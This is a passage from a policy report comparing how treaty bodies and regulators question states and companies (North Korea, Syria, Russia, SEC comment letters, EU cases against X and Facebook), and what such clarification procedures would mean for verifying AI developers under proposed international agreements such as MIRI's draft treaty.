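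Under the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997, the agency must normally let a state explain an inconsistency before it requests access. It can request access first if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but even then it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first report, on May 4, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated this from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

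IAEA inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre and used them to work out when plutonium had been separated there. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. By mid-1992, about 5% of the plutonium-241 would have decayed in material separated one year earlier, 9% after two years and 14% after three. The samples indicated several separation operations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that North Korea attributed to the same operation.

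The IAEA asked North Korea for explanations, but further analysis contradicted them. The measurements showed that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Inspecting two undeclared sites at Yongbyon might have settled this, because US satellite photographs suggested they held nuclear waste. North Korea said they were military sites and kept the inspectors out.

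On February 9, 1993, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of both sites. The agency had never demanded one against a state's will. North Korea refused, and on February 25 the IAEA's Board of Governors gave it one month to comply. On March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found the country in non-compliance on April 1, less than 11 months after the first report, and referred the case to the Security Council.

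The Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that the IAEA could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that North Korea had built a bomb. This is a narrow form of adverse inference, which holds the refusal against the state without claiming to know what it is hiding.

The Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant while IAEA inspectors watched, and the two governments put off the special inspection, which never took place. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

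The IAEA had about as strong a case as a verifier can hope for, with physical evidence that North Korea couldn't explain away, and it escalated quickly. It still couldn't get into the two buildings. Its questions did give other governments an early and well-founded warning, which helped bring about an eight-year freeze. The questions weren't the only cause, since North Korea also unloaded its reactor in 1994 and the United States considered a military strike.

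### Ten years of questions to Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to check whether the declaration was complete.

The team held repeated rounds of talks with Syrian officials, interviewed people who had worked on the programme, took samples and kept a list of outstanding issues. Syria replied with explanations and amendments to its declaration. In one case, Syria had declared that a facility had never produced chemical weapons, but the team's evidence indicated that Syria had made nerve agents there or loaded them into weapons. In 2021 Syria held up the next round of talks by refusing a visa to one of the team's experts.

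By the time Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the team had opened 26 issues and closed seven. The other 19 were still open after more than ten years.

Member states had tried to force the matter without using Article IX. As Chalmers and Wingo recount, the OPCW found good reason to think that Syria had carried out chemical attacks in 2017, about three years after the team began asking questions. The Executive Council then used a different power to demand a proper declaration. When Syria didn't provide one, the member states suspended some of its rights under the convention in 2021, including its vote at the OPCW, but this loss mattered little to a government fighting for survival.

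The new government promised to cooperate. In 2025 OPCW inspectors began visiting places that Assad's government had never declared and collecting documents and samples. The OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected to the old programme, over four times as many as Syria had declared in 2013. These are places to search, and some may never have held weapons, but the estimate supports the team's suspicion that the gaps in the declaration weren't due only to poor records.

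The Syrian procedure didn't automatically escalate after a poor answer, so Syria could keep talking for years without disclosing much. But the team's refusal to close the 19 issues stopped Assad's government from claiming that the OPCW had confirmed its declaration, and gave inspectors a starting point once they could move freely. If a verifier of AI developers can't yet disprove an answer, it could likewise leave the question open and record why.

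### The questions about Alexei Navalny

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Russia in August 2020 and received treatment in Germany. The OPCW confirmed that someone had poisoned him with a nerve agent of the Novichok group. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to ask Russia for four things:

- a detailed description of what it had done about the incident,
- the results, including an explanation of the OPCW's findings,
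- any further steps it planned,
- the status of a proposed OPCW visit to Russia.

The 45 states based their questions on Russia's duty to outlaw chemical weapons on its territory and punish their use. They didn't ask whether the Russian state had carried out the attack, though some of them had already said that it had. This gave Russia a chance to blame individuals. But Chalmers and Wingo point out that a cooperative answer would also have tacitly accepted that a Novichok attack had taken place in Russia.

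Russia replied well within the ten days. It called the suspicions "far-fetched" and questioned whether Novichok was involved, despite the OPCW's analysis. It also published confidential correspondence with Germany, France, Sweden and the OPCW, and sent its own questions about Navalny's treatment in Germany and the OPCW's work there. Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom answered these. The two sides then exchanged further statements and requests without getting closer to a resolution.

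Russia met the deadline, so it appeared to comply with the procedure. Article IX requires "information sufficient to answer the doubt", but when one state asks another directly, no neutral body decides whether the information is sufficient. Outsiders could use the OPCW's laboratory results to check one claim in the reply, that there might have been no Novichok, but they couldn't check an investigation that Russia hadn't described.

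None of the 45 states demanded a challenge inspection, for understandable reasons. An inspection request has to name a place, but the poisoning was more than a year old and a lethal dose of nerve agent is tiny. The chemical was already known, and searching a laboratory was unlikely to show who had used it. Governments that had already blamed Russia also had little to gain from an inspection that might find nothing.

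In 2018, after the Novichok attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, the United Kingdom questioned Russia through diplomatic channels. Russia objected that the United Kingdom should have used Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia's response to the Navalny questions, which were asked under Article IX, suggests that the choice of channel wasn't the real obstacle.

In October 2023, Germany and six other states asked Russia whether it had used riot control agents, such as tear gas, in combat in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. Russia said no and sent questions back to Germany. Both countries then took their requests to the Executive Council. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that the Navalny request may have attracted far more states because the OPCW had already identified the poison, but had reached no conclusion about the agents in Ukraine. In November 2024,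 the OPCW reported that samples from the front line contained CS, a common tear gas, but it didn't say who had used it.

### Two complaints about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a state with a complaint depends heavily on consultation. Members have held only two formal consultative meetings, one at Cuba's request in 1997 and one at Russia's in 2022.

In December 1996 Cuba detected an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. A Cuban airline pilot had reported a few months earlier that an American aircraft was releasing a substance over the island. Cuba concluded that the United States had spread the insects on purpose. The United States replied that its pilot had released smoke to warn the Cuban aircraft of his presence.

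In June 1997 Cuba asked for a meeting, and 81 member states attended it in Geneva from August 25 to 27. The United States produced the aircraft's flight manifest and specifications to show that the herbicide tanks had been full of fuel and couldn't have held insects. It also presented other ways the insects could have reached Cuba, such as high winds or trade. The member states had a month to send observations. At the end of the year, a group chaired by a British diplomat reported that it could not reach a definitive conclusion because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

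Only North Korea judged that the United States had broken the convention. The other states that sent observations were undecided or found too little evidence, and Cuba dropped the matter. Nobody could inspect the aircraft or confirm what had been in its tanks months earlier, but the American documents gave other states something specific to assess. The procedure left the accusation unproven and reduced support for it, which was probably the best outcome possible on that evidence. Cuba may also have achieved what it wanted by then, since it had aired its complaint before 81 governments.

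Russia's complaint concerned laboratories in Ukraine that the US Department of Defense had helped to fund. Russia submitted 23 working papers and 184 pages of scanned documents, parts of which were illegible. The United States and Ukraine brought scientists and lawyers to respond on each area of concern, but Russia kept repeating questions they had already addressed. According to the United States, before the meeting started, a joint statement was already circulating in which Russia and seven other countries declared that the questions remained unresolved. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation. Only China voted with it, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against and the ten other members abstained.

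A state can use a clarification procedure to spread an accusation as well as to test one. The convention doesn't limit the number of questions or require them to be relevant. Chalmers and Wingo warn that small delegations can't read and authenticate so much material, and may believe forgeries or doubt genuine documents.

### Ukraine's request before the invasion

On February 11, 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near Ukraine's border and in occupied Crimea. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed. Ukraine then called for a meeting with Russia and the other participating states, but Russia stayed away from the meetings that followed. At one of them, on February 18, the US ambassador estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, and Russia invaded on February 24.

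Other governments learned little from Russia's silence, because satellites had been photographing the build-up for months. After the request, though, Russia could no longer claim that nobody had given it a chance to explain. The request also gave the United States a formal occasion to present its figures to other governments, including some that still doubted that Russia would attack. But the next step in the Vienna Document was only another meeting, and Russia had good reason to think that missing it would have no consequences.

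### The first use of the Mine Ban procedure

In July 2025 mines injured several Thai soldiers near the border with Cambodia, permanently disabling two. *Thailand's Response under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Thailand, 2025) claims that the mines were newly laid, in areas that deminers had already cleared, and of a type that Cambodia's army is known to have. On July 24 Thailand asked the UN Secretary-General to obtain an explanation from Cambodia under Article 8 of the convention. The Delegation of Thailand (2025) later said that this was the first use of Article 8 in the convention's 26 years in force.

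More mines exploded on August 9 and 12, days after a ceasefire between Thailand and Cambodia. In a letter that month, Thailand's foreign ministry asked for clarification of those incidents too. Cambodia replied through the Secretary-General, but Thailand found the explanation unsatisfactory and submitted evidence from third parties, including observers from the regional organisation ASEAN.

Article 8 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention lets member states send up to nine experts to investigate for up to 14 days (printed in the convention's *Ending the Suffering and Casualties Caused by Anti-Personnel Mines*, 2025). The member states can authorize this by majority vote, or the accused state can invite the experts without a vote. At the annual meeting in December, Thailand asked for an independent fact-finding mission, according to The Nation's *Thailand tells Ottawa Convention meeting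 that Cambodia violated landmine ban*. In *Statement of Cambodia on request under article 8* (2025), Cambodia's mine action authority, CMAA, denies that the country has laid any mines since it joined the convention and calls for a cooperative investigation based on evidence.

Both governments therefore said they wanted an investigation. Experts could have examined the age and position of the mines, though a mission would have had more to examine in August than in December. On the dispute, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records only that the meeting "took note" of both countries' views and of the contacts so far.

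### The disputes compared

| Dispute | Answered in time? | Could anyone check the answer? | What followed? | Did asking help anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | It replied, but refused the inspection within the month allowed | Yes, by chemical analysis | Finding of non-compliance; Security Council | Yes: early warning, and pressure for a freeze |
| Syria, 2014–24 | Many replies, often late or incomplete | Partly, by samples and interviews | Suspension of some rights | Yes: amended declarations and a list of open issues |
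| Navalny, 2021 | Yes, without the information requested | Only the claim about the poison | More questions from both sides | A little: it put Russia's position on record |
| Cuba, 1997 | Yes | Partly, from documents | None; Cuba stopped | Yes: most states that commented found too little evidence |
| Ukraine, 2022 | No | There was no answer, but satellites showed the troops | Meetings without Russia | A little: it gave allies a forum |
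| Thailand and Cambodia, 2025 | Cambodia replied, but Thailand rejected the reply | Probably, by a visit to the minefields | Discussion at the annual meeting | Unclear |

Independent evidence made the biggest difference. The IAEA could contradict North Korea because it had measured the plutonium, and the OPCW's samples kept the Syrian issues open. But even excellent evidence didn't make a government give inspectors access if it was determined to refuse. The states asking the questions also had to decide what the consequences of a bad answer would be, and they usually hadn't agreed on this beforehand.

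These disputes are a poor basis for estimating how often questions work, because a question that works in private may never become public. In 2003 the United Kingdom gave other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention a rare account of its private questions. It had written to several states about gaps and oddities in their declarations, usually received written replies and often held follow-up talks. Some states corrected their declarations, and some invited British officials to visit a facility. In other cases doubts remained because accurate records of past activities no longer existed.

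The British account has no numbers and comes from a government describing its own diplomacy. The British foreign ministry also funded Chalmers and Wingo's report. The account is still plausible and fits Krass's argument for asking in private first. The practice also resembles what AI regulators would do most of the time, such as asking about a missing test or an inconsistent figure. The public disputes are a better guide to what happens when the respondent has done something serious and knows it.

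### Why has nobody demanded a challenge inspection?

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects a violation can have inspectors sent to any place in another member state. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. No state is publicly known to have used this right in the convention's first 28 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes such an inspection hard to block. To stop one, 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members would have to vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The inspected state cannot take part in the vote. Under the test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection would need 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so a divided council would stop it.

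The hopeful explanation for the disuse is that the right works as a threat. A state that receives a private question knows that a bad answer could bring inspectors, so it answers properly. The United Kingdom said in 2003 that it would turn to the formal procedure if a state refused to cooperate, and would request an inspection without asking first if a concern was "serious and urgent enough". The OPCW also routinely inspects declared sites, which reduces the need for surprise visits.

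The other explanation is that states see too many drawbacks in using the right. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. After the visit, the Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right, and may make it pay part of the cost. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they enter the site, which is long enough to empty a small laboratory. An inspection that finds nothing would seem to clear the accused state, even if it had moved the evidence. The accused state could also demand an inspection in return.

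The serious cases fit this second explanation better. The Salisbury attack was as urgent as any case British officials could have had in mind in 2003, but their government responded by imposing sanctions and expelling diplomats. The United States has publicly accused Iran and Myanmar of violating the convention, but by 2023 it hadn't sent either country a formal question under Article IX or requested an inspection. In Syria, the member states relied on special missions and Council decisions. If the threat of inspection had been credible, the accused governments would have been the most likely to feel it. The threat may still have encouraged honest answers about smaller matters, though that effect would leave little evidence.

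The United States and Russia were not reluctant to inspect each other under New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and together they made 328 before the visits stopped in 2020. Both sides expected these inspections, so requesting one did not imply an accusation. But New START's inspectors could visit only declared sites, while a challenge inspection is meant for places that a state has not declared.

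## What do clarification procedures achieve with companies in other fields?

Questions to companies should work better than questions between states. North Korea could expel its inspectors, but a company that wants to keep selling shares or services in a market has to keep dealing with that market's regulator, which can usually fine it for a false answer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has sent companies thousands of letters about their accounts, enough for researchers to analyze statistically. The European Commission has fewer cases against online platforms and merging companies, but they resemble its new dealings with AI developers more closely than the SEC's letters do.

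### Comment letters about company accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires SEC staff to review, at least once every three years, the financial statements of each company that regularly files reports. If something looks unclear or seems to break the accounting rules, they can send the company a comment letter. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), the staff may ask for more information, a correction, or a fuller account in a later filing. They can comment again if the reply leaves questions unresolved, and the company can ask them to reconsider. Once all questions are resolved, the staff confirm in writing that the review is complete.

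SEC staff usually want a reply within ten business days, but companies often ask for more time. Hudson Labs, a financial software company, gives the example of the Chinese carmaker NIO, which received a letter about its revenue in September 2022. NIO requested an extension and sent its full reply about a month later. The SEC then closed the review, and the correspondence became public after about another month.

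*Styles of regulators* (Do and Zhang, 2017) studied 4,798 exchanges between 2005 and 2015, which averaged 4.7 rounds, 69 days and ten topics. The study included only exchanges handled by a single staff member, so the averages may miss some of the more complicated cases. Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review* gives a shorter average of 48 days for 2019 to 2023, with about 77% of reviews finished within 60 days. A few take much longer. The review of Iconix Brand, which owns fashion labels, lasted 723 days and 29 rounds of correspondence.

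A company selling new shares has a strong reason to answer the SEC staff's comments, because it normally can't go ahead with the sale until it has resolved them. If its documents have serious deficiencies, the staff postpone the review until the company amends them. In *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018), the SEC announced that it would also publish the letters notifying companies of this.

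Questions about an annual report don't hold up a sale, so a company could put off answering them. Since December 2005, larger companies have had to disclose in the annual report whether any written SEC staff comments received more than 180 days before the end of the financial year remain unresolved. *Disclosure of Unresolved SEC Staff Comments* (2006) explains that they must describe the comments they consider material and may add their own position. For a company whose year ends in December, the rule covers comments received by early July. PLI's *Ever Seen a Disclosure in Item 1B in Form 10-K?* calls this "a very uncomfortable and very unusual disclosure", which suggests that most companies resolve comments before they have to disclose them. The company has to report the open question itself, so the rule doesn't require the SEC to prove anything.

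### What companies change after a letter

The clearest sign that an SEC comment letter exposed a real error is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Gunny and Hermis (2019), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, examined 26,620 annual reports from 2005 to 2013, of which 7,386 received a comment letter. They found 760 restatements disclosed between the first letter and the publication of the correspondence. After reading the documents, they attributed only 303 of these to the SEC's questions, so counting all 760 would have overstated the letters' effect by a factor of 2.5. The 303 restatements amount to about 4% of the reports that received a letter.

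Most letters therefore lead to a smaller change, such as a clearer explanation. Studies that Do and Zhang summarise found that companies frequently revised their reports after a letter, and that investors became less uncertain about asset values that companies had to estimate. Companies also rewrote their descriptions of business risks after a competitor received questions about its own. *Determinants and Consequences of SEC Comment Letters*, a review of the research, likewise concludes that the letters can improve reporting.

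Companies may adapt to a regulator's questions without becoming more honest. *The Switch Up* studied earnings management, the practice of shifting profits to make results look better. After a regulator's comment letter, companies did less of this through accounting choices, such as building up reserves in good years and releasing them in bad ones, and more through real business decisions, which could include postponing research or maintenance. Such decisions are harder to challenge in a review of the accounts, and they may damage the business. An AI developer could similarly improve its report of the test a regulator asked about and neglect the others.

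Questioning companies about their disclosures may also lead them to say less in public. *The SEC's Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure* found that when SEC staff drew on what executives had said in conference calls with investors, companies disclosed less in later calls. An AI regulator would face this problem if it mostly questioned the developers with the most detailed system cards. It could reduce the incentive to stay silent by putting the same questions to developers that had published nothing on the subject.

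In all these studies, an improvement after a letter might partly reflect the kind of company that receives one, because the SEC doesn't choose companies at random. Researchers also can't see which reports the staff reviewed without commenting, so Gunny and Hermis had to estimate this statistically.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025) found that staff in only one of nine industry offices consistently recorded why they had selected a company for an extra review. The law lists six risk factors to consider, but the SEC's internal guidance, in draft since 2017, covered only one.

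The length of a review also depends heavily on who conducts it. Do and Zhang ranked reviewers by how demanding they were, after allowing for differences between companies. A reviewer three quarters of the way up the ranking meant 52% more rounds and a 142% longer review than one a quarter of the way up. But the length of a review was not significantly related to the quality of the company's reporting, so a verifier shouldn't measure its success by how many questions it asks.

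### Does publishing the letters help?

The SEC has published comment letters and replies since May 2005. Before that, people could obtain letters through freedom of information requests, but they had to know to ask. Since 2012, the SEC has waited at least 20 business days after a review ends before publishing, instead of 45 days (SEC, 2011).

*The Effect of Enforcement Transparency*, by Duro, Heese and Ormazabal, uses data from 1998 to 2013 to compare reviews before and after the SEC's 2004 decision to publish its comment letters. After the change, investors responded more strongly to earnings announcements that companies made during reviews, which suggests that they took the figures more seriously. The paper concludes that the letters seem to work once they are public. However, other accounting reforms under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect in the same years, so publication may not explain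 all of the difference.

Publication also changed how SEC staff behaved, according to research by Hutton, Shu and Zheng described in Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* (2021). *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators’ Effort* (2024) notes that publication could instead make regulators more lenient, because evidence from consumer inspections suggests that officials sometimes soften public findings to avoid confrontation. Public letters at least let outsiders see whether the staff accepted a weak answer.

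Outsiders can also check whether companies do what they promised. Audit Analytics, which collects the letters, found six cases in which SEC staff noticed that a company's filing didn't match its earlier replies. In some of them, the company had agreed to add a passage and then left it out.

### The European Commission's case against X

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and lets the Commission question them. Days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Commission sent its first request to X, asking how the platform was dealing with illegal content and disinformation. X had six days to answer questions about its crisis procedures and 19 days to answer the rest.

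| Date | What the Commission did | Days since first request |
|---|---|---|
| October 12, 2023 | Sent the first request | 0 |
| December 18, 2023 | Opened formal proceedings | 67 |
| July 12, 2024 | Issued preliminary findings | 274 |
| January 17, 2025 | Demanded internal documents on X's recommendation system and ordered X to preserve records | 463 |
| December 5, 2025 | Fined X €120 million | 785 |

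The European Commission's €120 million fine against X was the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It came almost two years after the Commission opened proceedings (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). According to the Commission, X had misled users with a "verified" badge that anyone could buy, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and failed to give researchers access to public data (European Commission, 2025, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

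None of these breaches was the main subject of the first request, and an outsider can largely check them by using the site. When the Commission imposed the fine, it had not finished its investigation of illegal content, which depended much more on X's internal records. Short deadlines for the first answers did little to speed up that more difficult investigation.

The Commission moved much faster against TikTok in April 2024. It gave the company 24 hours to supply a risk assessment for TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok missed the deadline, the Commission opened proceedings on April 22, and TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw them. The Commission's question was narrow, and the lack of a risk assessment was itself a possible breach. Table.Media's *DSA* (2025) reports that the Commission also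 closed a case against TikTok on the basis of commitments when it fined X.

The share of requests that led to proceedings would be a poor measure of success, because the Commission sent X several requests, and a platform that fixes a problem after the first request may never face proceedings.

### Facebook's false answer about WhatsApp

When large companies merge, they have to notify the European Commission and answer its questions. In August 2014, Facebook notified its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp, for which it had agreed to pay about $19 billion. Facebook told the Commission, both in the notification and in answer to a separate request for information, that it couldn't reliably and automatically match its users with WhatsApp's. The Commission approved the deal on October 3.

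The falsehood emerged in August 2016, when WhatsApp announced new terms of service that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission sent Facebook its objections in December and fined the company €110 million on May 18, 2017. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) states that such linking was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. The Commission described the breach as "at least negligent".

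The error in Facebook's answer surfaced about two years later because the company decided to use the ability it had denied having, not through any check of the answer. If Facebook had kept the two services apart, the error might have gone unnoticed.

The approval stood because in 2014 the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had found no competition problem in that case either. An AI regulator could copy this sensible precaution. When a developer says its model can't use a certain laboratory tool, the regulator can ask whether the safeguards would be adequate if the model could. If they would be, a false claim does less damage, and if not, the regulator knows to check the claim first.

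Agence Europe's *Facebook fined €110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp* reports that the fine could have been twice as high, but the Commission took Facebook's cooperation into account. The European consumer organisation BEUC regretted that the Commission hadn't reconsidered its approval of the acquisition. The fine was still much larger than earlier ones. Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017) explains that the limit on such fines was €50,000 until 2004, when the EU raised it to 1% of worldwide revenue.

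A rival or customer can expose a false answer much sooner. In January 2017, General Electric told the Commission that it was not developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. The Commission learned from a third party that the company was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. General Electric withdrew its merger notification within about three weeks and later submitted a corrected version. The Commission fined it €52 million in 2019.

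### When would a false answer pay?

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $60 billion. The maximum fine for model providers under the EU's AI Act, 3% of turnover, would be $1.8 billion. If the developer thinks the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering a false answer, the expected fine is $180 million, about one day's turnover.

Now suppose that an honest answer would force the developer to postpone a release, at a cost of $500 million in profit. A developer that cared only about money would lie whenever

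gain from lying > chance of detection × fine.

At the maximum fine, the regulator would need at least a 28% chance of detection to remove the incentive. If it imposed only half the maximum, as in Facebook's case, it would need 56%. If the chance of detection were 10%, the fine would have to be $5 billion, or more than 8% of turnover. The calculation leaves out reputational damage and any restriction on the developer's model, but it shows why a possible fine of billions of dollars may not deter much if nobody can check the answers.

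Publication makes lying riskier, since customers and investors may react to an exposed falsehood long before a regulator imposes a fine. It also makes a lie more likely to be detected, because former engineers can read a published letter and may recognise a false statement in it.

Executives who risk prison for signing a false answer will probably ask colleagues for evidence first. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their companies' reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. The executive would have to serve that sentence personally, whereas a company can treat a fine as a business expense. The disadvantage of personal liability is that frightened executives may give the narrowest answer their lawyers can defend.

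Duties to preserve records give regulators more time to detect false answers. If a false answer takes two years to surface, the regulator has to establish what the company knew when it gave the answer, and it can't do that if the messages and test logs no longer exist. In the X case, the Commission ordered the company to keep documents about future changes to its recommendation system through the end of 2025. In the US, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. An AI developer would have to keep model checkpoints as well as documents, because a regulator can't rerun a test on a model that the developer has deleted.

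### Questions a company may refuse to answer

In *Orkem*, a 1989 price-fixing case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents from a company, even if they help to prove an infringement, but may not force it to give answers that amount to admitting one. The Court struck out questions about the purpose of the measures the producers had taken on prices, because answering them could have meant admitting an infringement.

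The Court based this protection on companies' general rights of defence, so AI developers would probably invoke it too. The Commission could safely ask which test machines were connected to the internet on a certain date, who knew about it, and which documents recorded it. A company could more easily challenge the question "Why did you fail to isolate your models adequately?"

Individuals have stronger protection than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court held that a person under investigation for insider dealing may stay silent if the answers could expose them to punishment of a criminal nature, but it declined to give companies the same right. A regulator that interviews a developer's engineers therefore has to consider whether it might later punish them personally. Personal liability could also make some witnesses less willing to talk.

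Legal privilege protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer. In EU competition law, it covers advice connected with the client's rights of defence, provided that the lawyer is independent and entitled to practise in the European Economic Area. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that advice from a company's own in-house lawyers doesn't qualify. US law can protect such advice. If a US developer has its legal department write the internal report on an incident, the report may therefore be privileged in the US but still available to the European Commission.

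Legal privilege doesn't cover the facts themselves. A developer can't protect its test logs by sending them to an outside lawyer, though it could withhold the lawyer's opinion of what they prove. A regulator should therefore request the original logs as well as the company's incident report.

The regulator also has to explain why it is asking. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice annulled the European Commission's demand for information from the cement producer HeidelbergCement because the demand described the suspected infringement too vaguely. A regulator that wants to protect a whistleblower therefore has to describe the suspected breach clearly enough to satisfy a court, while leaving out details that only the whistleblower could have known.

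### Company accounts and safety evaluations

SEC staff don't normally check a company's figures against its books, and the SEC warns that a review doesn't guarantee accurate or complete disclosure. By the time the staff read an annual report, a licensed auditor has examined the underlying records. The company, the auditor and the SEC also use the same accounting standards, so if the staff ask why a company counted a sale in March instead of April, all three can consult the same rule.

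Safety evaluations have no settled standards or licensed auditors. If a regulator asks why a developer gave its model only one million tokens for a biology test, the developer can reply that no rule requires more. The regulator can point out that the budget was small, but it has no equivalent of an accounting standard to cite.

This also makes comparisons of staff numbers misleading. The SEC's review programme has just under 300 employees for more than 7,400 companies, or about 25 companies each, and completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports in two years. The AI Office has far more staff for each company it questions, but its staff have to do some of the work that an auditor does before an SEC review begins.

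The procedures also differ in the leverage they give regulators. A company that needs clearance for a merger or a share sale loses time if it answers badly, whereas an AI developer can usually release its model while the regulator is still reading the reply.

Facebook's statement about WhatsApp is closer to an AI safety claim than anything in a company's financial accounts, because it concerned what a technology could do. The Commission could hold Facebook responsible because Facebook's staff had known that the matching was possible. A developer that reports that its model can't help design a weapon may sincerely believe this and be wrong. Its records would then contain no evidence of a lie, and someone would have to test the model to find the error.

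## What would a clarification procedure in an international AI agreement look like?

States that question each other about AI would lack most of the leverage that regulators have over companies. They would have to write a procedure into an agreement, which any state could refuse to sign or later leave. One of three detailed proposals from 2024 and 2025 is a full draft treaty with articles on questions, deadlines and penalties. By November 2026, the United States and China had only begun to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

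### Three proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers AI much smarter than humans an extinction risk. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would have to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared site. They would also have to submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days.

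Under Article XI of MIRI's draft agreement, any member can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. MIRI halved this because digital developments spread quickly, and thought even five days might be too long.

If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the state that asked can turn to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council can order a challenge inspection, and the inspected state must give access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decisions on a dispute.

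Scher and Thiergart's survey focuses on how the United States and China could check each other and doesn't cover enforcement. They consider how to find AI chips, confirm that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and make sure that a safety evaluation is genuine. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if verification had to start very soon, because letting inspectors in can often make up for missing technology.

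Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but could within five years if they made a serious effort. They answer "maybe" for a shared system for detecting AI emergencies on the same timescale. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then, partly because armed forces would resist the checks.

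The MIRI draft relies on verifying data centre computing now, which seems to contradict this. The disagreement is mostly about how much intrusion states would accept. MIRI would put inspectors inside data centres and switch off any chips whose use nobody could check. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty might have to cover military and intelligence computing without exposing its secrets, and that requires equipment nobody has installed yet. (MIRI's Aaron Scher is an author of all three works, so where they do agree, they provide less support for each other than three independent studies would.)

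### An idle cluster that gives off heat

Suppose countries A and B are the United States and China, in either order, and both have joined the agreement MIRI drafted. A has registered a hall with 10,000 H100s as switched off. The agreement lets its technical body confirm this with inspectors or other approved methods, and here the body has approved seals and a power meter. One night B's satellites detect about 7 megawatts of heat from the building, which is what 10,000 H100s use at full power. The meter in the hall reads almost zero.

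Someone may have bypassed the meter, or A may have filled the hall next door with ordinary servers, which the draft discourages but doesn't forbid. B can't tell which from a satellite, because heat shows that machines are running but not what they are computing. So B asks A for an explanation.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the concern | B tells A, the Council and the head of the technical body | No limit | How much of its evidence B must share |
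| Acknowledge | A | 36 hours | What a missed deadline means |
| Clarify | A | 5 days | What the answer must contain, and whether the five days start with B's notice or A's acknowledgement |
| Ask the Council for help | B | No limit | Who decides that the answer was inadequate |
| Approve an inspection | A and B, by consensus | No limit for the vote; access within 24 hours of approval | How long A may delay, and when the inspectors must report |
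| Find a violation | A and B, by consensus | No limit | What standard of proof applies |
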